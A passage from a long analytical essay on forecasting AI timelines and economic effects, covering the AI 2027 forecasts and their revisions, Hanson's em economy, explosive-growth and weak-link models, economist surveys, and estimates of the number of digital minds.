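There are only two past transitions to learn from. If the logarithms of their speed-ups are random draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, the standard 90% prediction range for a third draw gives a doubling time between 14 minutes and 500 years. The range is so wide because two data points give almost no information about spread. Hanson's narrower range requires the further assumption that the next speed-up will lie between or near the first two.

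The number of modes is also uncertain. Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials fitted the data about as well as three modes combined in a more complicated way. Estimates of ancient output are partly guesswork, so they can fit both Kremer's smooth curve, in which the growth rate rises continuously, and Hanson's steps, in which it stays constant for centuries and then jumps. Hanson described his conclusion as only weakly suggested by the evidence, which seems right. The history is good evidence that growth regimes can change, but it tells us little about when the next change will come or how large it will be.

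### Long-range forecasts by experts

Few studies have tested forecasts that look ten years or more ahead. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past attempts for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and learned little from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score, and forecasters rarely gave probabilities. There was usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, so he could not tell whether a correct one had been difficult. It was also often unclear whether the forecasters had a strong incentive to be accurate.

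The psychologist Philip Tetlock and three colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, when he asked specialists and generalists for the probabilities of certain political changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022, even the 25-year forecasts from 1997 could be checked. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy also fell faster for borders, where expertise had not helped over shorter periods, than for nuclear weapons.

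The study deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a good chance. Most countries neither acquire nuclear weapons nor lose territory in a given decade. If a change happens in 5% of cases, someone who answers 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent but requires no insight. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons is evidence that some knowledge stays useful for 25 years, but it does not show that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead in a period of rapid change.

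One study suggests that the accuracy of technology forecasts depends heavily on the field. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely before 2000, and Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge them. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Chips improved at a very steady rate throughout that period, so people who extended the trend in computing did well.

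### The MATH benchmark

In 2022, AI progress on mathematics problems sped up far more than forecasters had expected. The previous year, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts on several benchmarks, with prizes for accuracy. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, of which the best system then solved about 7%. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, roughly the level they had expected in 2025.

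Google's Minerva model produced most of the jump. Its developers trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, had it work through problems step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Each technique was known, but nobody had combined them at that scale. Extrapolating the earlier trend would not have shown what a better method could do.

Forecasters also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, but they overestimated it on a test of how well models handle deliberately distorted images. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on *AI 2027*, wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on the two language benchmarks, and he moved his median date for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) consider such surprises dangerous in themselves, because safety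 measures fall behind when capabilities arrive sooner than experts expect.

Larger groups of experts have also changed their forecasts by amounts that a single year's news can hardly explain. Sarma and colleagues report that, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, but rewording the question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

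More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, were furthest behind. AI experts were closer but still too slow. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Stretching their six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have worked quite well. Todd includes his own figures for the end of 2026 among those that were too low. Fast progress over those 18 months favoured the most optimistic forecasters, so these results are weaker evidence of who would do best in a slowdown.

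### The making of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge, but Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reaches a similar verdict on the technical predictions. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents, and he gave a good estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of his predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture failed. Nardo credits the technical successes to a willingness to extend straight lines on logarithmic graphs even when the results sounded like science fiction, and doubts that this method works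 for politics.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. That was the authors' modal year, the year they thought most likely, and their medians were later, but many readers took it as their central forecast. A mode and a median can differ a great deal. If an event has a 15% chance of happening in each year from 2027 on, provided it has not already happened, the most likely year is 2027, but the chance that it has happened first passes 50% in 2031.

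This confusion affected the news coverage when the group published a new model in December 2025. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026), following the Guardian, reported that the date for automated coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several newspapers had compared the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one, and had presented a result based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. The medians had still moved later, though by less than the headlines implied.

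The table gives the two men's median forecasts for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The earliest forecasts used slightly different definitions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | Kokotajlo joined OpenAI; Lifland had underestimated MATH |
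| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Faster progress than Lifland expected, such as GPT-4 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Early versions of the *AI 2027* timelines model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than the scenario; early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can do |

### Critics of the model

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's measure of task length. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, objects to the model's assumptions, above all that task length could grow superexponentially.

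In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then all the doublings there could ever be take

D(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10D

With a first doubling of five months, AI could handle tasks of unlimited length after 50 months, whether it started with one-hour tasks or one-second tasks. Under steady doubling, starting from one-second tasks would add almost 12 doublings, or about five years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and barely on how capable AI is today.

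The modellers chose this shape because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make the measure infinite at a finite date. If they are right, the curve must bend upwards at some point, but this does not show that the bend has begun or that 10% per doubling is the right figure.

Lifland checked *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) for errors before it appeared, and he and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. By then Lifland had released an updated model, which titotal wrote in the critique met some of the objections but not most of them.

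Other commentators argued over what such a model is for. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model must match past data, and finds titotal's standard too strict in places. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique but defends the use of imperfect models. Its author had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. One critic of this defense pointed to the economist Paul Samuelson, whose 1961 textbook gave 1984 and 1997 as dates by which Soviet output might overtake American output. By 1980, the dates had slipped to 2002 and 2012. The critic argued that Samuelson's model was worse than having none because it lent authority to a mistake about the Soviet economy.

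### Longer timelines in December 2025

The group's new model, the AI Futures Model, produced later forecasts. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributed the shift to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about task length | 1 year |
| A smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
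| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments, which the old model left out | 1 year |

Very little of this shift came from observing AI progress. Slower-than-expected growth in the length of tasks AI could do with 80% success accounted for about 0.6 of the five years. The largest change corrected a conceptual mistake and a bug. The old model had assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find, which amounts to setting β to zero in the growth law, so a permanent doubling of research effort would double the growth rate forever. A coding error had also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder.

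The revised takeoff was also slower. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model, with median inputs and counting only improvements in research judgement, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, although doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

The shape of the curve still mattered a great deal. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the forecast date for fully automated coding was 2029 if growth in task length was superexponential and 2034 if it was steady. Changing the doubling time to four months moved the steady-growth date to 2030. He suspected that the trend had been temporarily faster since 2024 because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error. He expected progress to slow within a year or two, though he thought the curve might have begun to bend upwards.

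### Shorter timelines in 2026

Progress did not slow. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

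Kokotajlo had changed two inputs. He shortened the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4, after METR revised its measurements and new models kept up the faster trend. He also cut the length of task that an automated coder must be able to do from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple calculation that starts from one-hour tasks and counts 2,000 working hours in a year, AI needs 12.6 doublings to reach three-year tasks, which take 69 months at the old pace. Cutting the requirement to one year saves about nine months, and the faster pace then saves about 16 more. The faster pace came mostly from data, while the shorter requirement was a judgement about what coding requires.

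In August the group switched its main measure from task length to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what task length corresponded to an automated coder. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027, but such surveys tend to exaggerate.

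Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. By July, new data had raised that figure to about 75%. Giving equal weight to each prediction, instead of each category of prediction, also raised the original mean to 75%.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

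All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods to reach these forecasts.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
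|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

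The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods use data from the same company and some use METR's estimate directly. In addition, the last method keeps only the rare simulations that matched the METR estimate, so its answer comes from the part of the model that its makers had considered least likely. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

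The forecast has drawn criticism from both sides. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100, though he credits *AI 2027* with warning that such a gap might exist. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many forecasters overreacted to METR's report because they had underreacted to earlier evidence. He points out that six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

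### Failure or updating

Good forecasters change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, so the number of revisions alone is little evidence of how good a forecaster is. A predicted date can also slip without the forecaster having made a mistake. If an event always has a 15% chance of happening in the coming year, each year it doesn't happen moves its median date a year later. But Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later during 2025, far more than the passage of time would explain.

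A better test is whether the direction of the revisions was predictable. Forecasters who expect to raise a probability next month should raise it now. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, which suggests each revision was too small. Since then, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians have both moved later and then earlier again.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) studied a stricter condition. If p is the probability of an event, then for a rational forecaster the squared changes in p should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), which measures the remaining uncertainty. Suppose someone's probability of human-level AI before 2028 went from 50% to 20% and back to 50%. The squared changes add up to 0.18, but uncertainty has not fallen. A rational forecaster can occasionally follow a path like this, but one who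 did so on most questions would be reacting to noise.

The group's revisions also had different causes. The 2026 changes mostly followed new measurements, while most of the December 2025 delay came from correcting errors in the April 2025 model that the group could have found at the time. Yet the repaired model is further from the group's present view than the faulty one was, because the old errors had pushed the date earlier and happened to offset whatever the new model was missing. If superhuman AI does arrive in 2027, that will be poor evidence that the original model was sound.

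The speed-up that had less than a 4% chance raises a similar question about the new model. Suppose a forecaster had given 90% credence to a model that put the chance at 4%, and 10% credence to a rival that put it at 40%. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should raise their credence in the rival to 53%. Lifland and colleagues look for what was wrong with their model but reach no firm conclusion. Until they find the fault, conditioning the same model on the surprising results can only partly correct the forecast.

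Anyone can check the November forecast at the end of 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI development before then. A miss would be only weak evidence against the forecaster. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, compares it to the 2016 American election, when Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while others gave him about 1%. Had Clinton won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility. Similarly, suppose one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 60% chance and another gives it 45%. If it doesn't arrive by the end of that year, an observer who had trusted them equally should then put 42% of their trust in the first and 58% in the second.

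## Forecasting an economy of AI workers

A forecaster who correctly predicted when the first superhuman AI researcher would arrive would still not know what would happen to wages and output afterwards. Forecasting an economy of AI workers usually takes three steps. First, the forecaster estimates how many copies of an AI worker the world's chips can run. Next, they use supply and demand to work out what each copy earns. Finally, they put the copies into a production function, an equation that relates an economy's inputs to its output. A fast takeoff magnifies mistakes at every step.

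### The age of em

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed forecast of this kind. It describes a world economy run by brain emulations, which he calls ems. Engineers would make an em by scanning a person's brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. The em would have that person's skills and mental habits, and its owner could train it for a job and then copy it a million times.

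Hanson supposes that ems are cheap to make, then applies standard results from physics, economics and other fields to work out what their world would be like. He relies on several further assumptions:

- Engineers can copy ems and run them at different speeds, but cannot redesign them much, because they still understand brains poorly.
- Other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive.
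- Markets are competitive and governments regulate them lightly.
- Governments do not join together to restrict copying, which would take close surveillance of the whole world.

Hanson's wage forecast relies on ems being easy to copy. If the hardware for one em rents for $1 an hour and a job pays $30, anyone who can copy a suitable em makes $29 an hour by adding another, so people keep adding copies until the wage falls and little profit remains. Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once employers can choose among ems made from 1,000 different people. The forecast ties wages to the price of hardware but doesn't predict that price. If demand for ems grew faster than factories could make chips, hardware rents and wages would both rise, but most of the money would go to the owners of the chips.

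Copying also removes a limit on growth. Factories today can make machines quickly, but they cannot make workers. In an em economy they could make both, so the whole economy could double about as fast as factories can produce their own mass in new equipment. Hanson estimates a doubling time of a few weeks, based partly on how long this takes today and partly on the speed-ups between his past growth modes. In his Angle Journal article *Brain emulation economies the next stage of human development* (2015), he estimates that the transition from today's growth to monthly doubling would take less than a decade.

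Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, concludes that within two years the em economy would be thousands to perhaps billions of times larger than the human one. Small differences in the doubling time can produce this range. Over two years, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold if it doubled every two months (12 doublings), 17 million-fold if it doubled every month (24 doublings) and 27 billion-fold if it doubled every three weeks (about 35 doublings).

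Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, which makes it very hard to forecast by date. He thought ems might be cheap within about a century. If the era lasts two years and is equally likely to begin at any time in the next hundred, a forecast that ems will run the economy in a particular year, such as 2070, has about a 2% chance of being right, even if Hanson is right about everything that happens during the era.

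Even in an era this short, wages, customs and laws that depend only on ems would have plenty of time to settle. Hanson's typical em thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, so two calendar years would feel to it like two thousand. If the economy doubled every month, each doubling would feel to the em like 83 years, which is slower than economic growth seems to people now. Anything that has to wait for people would have much less time to settle, and even a lawsuit between two humans could last longer than the era.

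The difference in speed creates a problem for Hanson's forecast about people. He expects them to lose their wages but grow rich from what they own, and he compares them to retirees, whom others rarely kill or rob. By his own figures, ems would have to respect human property for what felt to them like one or two thousand years. Hanson concedes that what happens to humans is harder to predict because they would be marginal to the em economy.

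A more basic objection is that other AI may arrive before brain emulations. Hanson expected emulations first, judging by AI's progress up to that time. That now looks wrong, because companies already use AI agents for research tasks that take people several hours, while nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

Hanson's wage argument mostly applies to AI workers too, because it covers any worker that is a computer program. But a few companies control the best AI models and could charge well above the cost of running them until rivals caught up. His growth forecast changes more, because engineers can redesign AI systems with help from AI, so the software loop could multiply AI workers faster than factories build chips. Most of his social predictions depend on ems being copies of people. For instance, he expects ems to be unusually religious and to rise early because people with those traits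 are more productive today, but that is very weak evidence about AI systems that aren't copied from people.

Hanson anticipated some of these objections. He briefly considers faster progress in AI software as a variation on his main scenario, and argues that the em economy would double many times before human-level AI software appeared. Even if that took only a year, it would be a long era by em standards. To critics who think nobody can foresee social change, he replies that past forecasters did at least dimly foresee the effects of disruptive technologies. I find this persuasive about the consequences of a given technology, but a forecaster also has to know which technology comes first, and the order Hanson expected looked wrong within ten years.

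### Digital people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes a similar but less detailed argument. In *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series on the blog Cold Takes, he argues that the ability to copy human minds could cause an explosion in productivity. The copies, which he calls digital people, could do research and produce goods, so more output would again support more minds, as it did before richer families began to have fewer children. Whether these workers would have experiences is a separate question.

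Hanson describes a passing era, whereas Karnofsky is mostly interested in where the process ends. He thinks it could end in a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy, so its exact timing matters less to his argument. Even a delay of 500 years would barely show on a timeline of the galaxy. He still estimated the chance of AI that could start the process at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He also admits that he could have said more about how complete automation must be to have these effects, which is the subject of much of the dispute among growth economists.

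### How little automation might be enough

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for explosive (superexponential) growth that depends on two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research, such as chip design, makes researchers in other fields more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

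A simplified example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each 1% rise in output pays for research and AI workers that raise output by a further G%. That rise pays for another, and so on, so the total rise in per cent is

1 + G + G² + G³ + … = 1/(1 − G)

The total is 2% if G is 0.5 and 10% if G is 0.9. If G is 1 or more, the total has no limit. AI raises G because people can use extra output to buy more AI workers, whereas they cannot buy more people.

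In the model that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues present in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, whether growth becomes explosive depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly returns to research diminish in technology sectors, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. Using published estimates for the first two, they find that growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would double long-run growth, so the last few percentage points before that threshold add far more growth than the first few. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy toward the threshold about ten times as much as automating a task in the production of final goods.

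In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues call this an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation. It leaves out bottlenecks, which are tasks that only people can do and that hold back everything else. As in the software growth law, an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach a singularity, so passing 13% automation would not show that one was near.

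### How well AI can replace other inputs

The 13% threshold depends on an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1 between tasks. At that value, enough AI work can make up for a shortage of anything else, although each extra unit helps less than the last. An example shows how much depends on this number. Let A be AI work and X all other inputs, such as human work and buildings. Both start at 1 and have equal shares. Output is

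Y = (½A^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(AX). The table shows the factor by which output rises if AI work increases and the other inputs stay at 1.

| Increase in AI work | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |

Output forecasts that assume σ is 0.5 and those that assume it is 2 differ by only 9% after a doubling, which would be hard to detect in economic data, but by a factor of 133 after a thousandfold increase. If σ is 0.5, output can never more than double, because the other inputs do not grow.

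Takeoff speed determines how soon this disagreement matters. A thousandfold increase in AI work takes about ten doublings. If AI work doubled every ten years, that increase would take a century, and economists could revise their estimates of σ along the way. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that pace, ten doublings would take less than six years, even if the software did not improve.

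### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation is the basis of most models of the software loop, thinks σ is well below 1. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

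Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while the rest stay the same. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and at that value, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Making half of all paid labour, about a third of GDP, infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 20%. With a σ of 0.75, the same change to labour would more than triple GDP.

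Historical data support a σ below 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If σ were 1 and all tasks mattered equally, the share of income going to the owners of machines would have risen by as much. It rose only from 35% to 42%. The task figures are shaky, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over. They call this measurement "heroic".

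Automation still matters when there are weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of US productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had. Most of the gain came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. An economy can therefore grow much faster than the formula above implies if machines keep taking over the remaining weak links.

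The two models differ mainly in how quickly that would happen. Jones and Tonetti simulate two cases. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

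In the first case, long-run growth depends on something nobody could observe for decades. Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task, one in which people always keep 3% of tasks, and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth eventually explodes in the first future and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second, but the three are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

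For the future in which the human share shrinks towards zero, their long-run growth rate is

g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, which the paper sets at 1% a year, and Φ (phi) measures the overall strength of the feedback, much like G above. A Φ of 0.90 gives growth of 9% a year, and 0.95, the paper's value for American business, gives 19%. A shortcut in the same paper puts Φ at about 0.98, which would give about 42%. If Φ is 1 or more, growth explodes. The economy would take more than a century to get close to any of these three rates, because feedback speeds growth up very slowly when Φ is this close to 1.

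The computer-industry case has a Φ of 2.06, far above the threshold. The approximation 1/((Φ − 1)g) puts the singularity 23 years after the simulation starts in 2020. This is the formula 1/(εg) from the software growth law, with Φ − 1 in place of ε. In the full simulation, the singularity takes about 40 years to arrive, because machines need that long to take over the last weak links.

Critics of the weak-link forecasts mostly accept the mechanism but think Jones and Tonetti underestimate how soon AI will remove the weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% in 2040, compared with the 13% it reports for Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes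 the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to their views on weak links.

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important but show that sufficiently fast automation of new tasks can outweigh them. So whether the economy follows the six-year simulation or accelerates gradually over 40 years depends on how quickly AI learns the tasks it cannot yet do. Forecasters cannot infer that speed from past data if a takeoff changes it.

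The risks from AI could be high even if growth is low. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links can make AI more dangerous even as they delay its benefits, because someone can do enormous damage by breaking a single link, such as the financial system.

### Slow diffusion

Firms may also fail to use AI for work that it can already do. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly.

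When AI spreads slowly through the economy, near-term growth is easier to forecast but is a worse guide to what AI can do. Suppose the typical firm uses AI that is five years behind the best. If AI becomes twice as efficient every two years, the best systems are about six times as efficient as the firm's. If it becomes twice as efficient every four months, they are about 33,000 times as efficient. Misjudging the lag by one year changes the estimated efficiency of the typical firm's AI by a factor of 1.4 in the slower case and 8 in the faster one.

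The five-year lag might shrink. As the best AI pulled further ahead, the reward for adopting it would grow, and new companies could start with AI workers instead of reorganising around them. Existing rules and contracts would slow adoption, most of all in medicine, law and other fields where a person has to take responsibility.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and others to forecast American growth both overall and under different speeds of AI progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 while matching their cost and reliability. The table gives the median forecasts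 of annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* also gives the economists' median growth forecasts for 2050, which were 2% under slow progress and 2.8% under moderate progress. Even in the rapid scenario, growth stays below the postwar boom's average of about 4%. By 2050, the economy in that scenario would be about 25% larger than in the overall forecast, a gap similar to the growth of the past decade.

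Economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, but this low probability cannot explain why they expect so little growth if it happens. Their most common explanation was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, and many compared it to electricity, cars and personal computers. Some also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, or social unrest.

Karger and colleagues found that the economists' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. If so, better measurements of AI progress would leave much of the disagreement unresolved. Even if AI passed every test in the rapid scenario, economists could still disagree about σ and about how long firms would take to adopt AI.

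Other published scenarios cover a much wider range. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out several. At the low end, in a scenario based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's work, AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year to growth, and the economy would be 1.2 times its present size after ten years. At the high end, in a scenario based on the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of growth of 30% a year or more, it would be about 14 times its present size.

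Bayesian Investor, who took part in the survey as a superforecaster, also expected growth on that scale, giving the rapid scenario a 49% chance and predicting growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. At that rate, the economy would be about 260 times as large after 20 years, compared with 1.6 times at the survey's typical forecast of 2.5%.

Such forecasts don't show up in medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the participants' full probability ranges, they also capped growth at 10% a year to limit the effect of outliers, although some experts had predicted much more. This is a sensible way to describe typical opinion, but it removes the outcomes that a fast takeoff would produce. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance to growth of 2.5% a year for 20 years and a 5% chance to 30%. The median outcome is an economy 1.6 times its present size, while the average is about 11 times.

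## Forecasting the number of digital minds

The gap between the median and the average matters even more in forecasts of digital minds. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives a median of 1.3 billion digital minds for 2050 and an average of 12 billion. It counts systems with certain outward traits, whether or not they have experiences. Caviola and Saad asked experts about systems with subjective experience, and about how their total welfare capacity would grow rather than how many there would be.

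### Demand for digital minds

Shiller looks for five traits: consistent goals, a stable and distinctive personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system does not need all five. To compare systems, he rates each trait from 1 to 3, adds the ratings and squares the total, because he thinks the traits reinforce one another. A system with a total of 10 therefore counts as about twice as much of a mind as one with a total of 7. A chatbot that gives clever answers but has no lasting goals or personality would hardly qualify.

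His demand estimate covers 17 possible uses, including virtual friends, robot pets and artificial employees. For robot pets, the model gives a 50% chance that no adequate product ever reaches the market. If one does, it arrives around 2028 to 2032, and roughly 1% of potential customers buy it at first. Ownership then grows by −10% to 150% a year until about 20% of potential customers have one. At the midpoint of 70% a year, reaching 20% takes less than six years. After that, the number of robot pets grows at the same rate as the pool of potential customers, about 4% a year.

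The model draws its inputs at random many times, and Shiller adds up the results for all the uses.

| Year | Median | Average | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. His median forecast more than doubles every year between 2030 and 2035, then grows by about 12% a year. Growth slows because most of the uses in it serve individual people, who each want a limited number of friends and assistants.

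Shiller warns that adding up the forecasts for each use has limits, since one product's success may help or hurt another's. Adding medians can also make the total too low. Suppose two products each have an independent 40% chance of reaching a billion units and otherwise sell none. The median for each is zero, so the medians add up to zero, but there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, so the median of the total is a billion. Shiller's median column is probably too low for this reason, and his highest column is probably too high because it assumes that every product does extremely well at once.

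### The supply of chips

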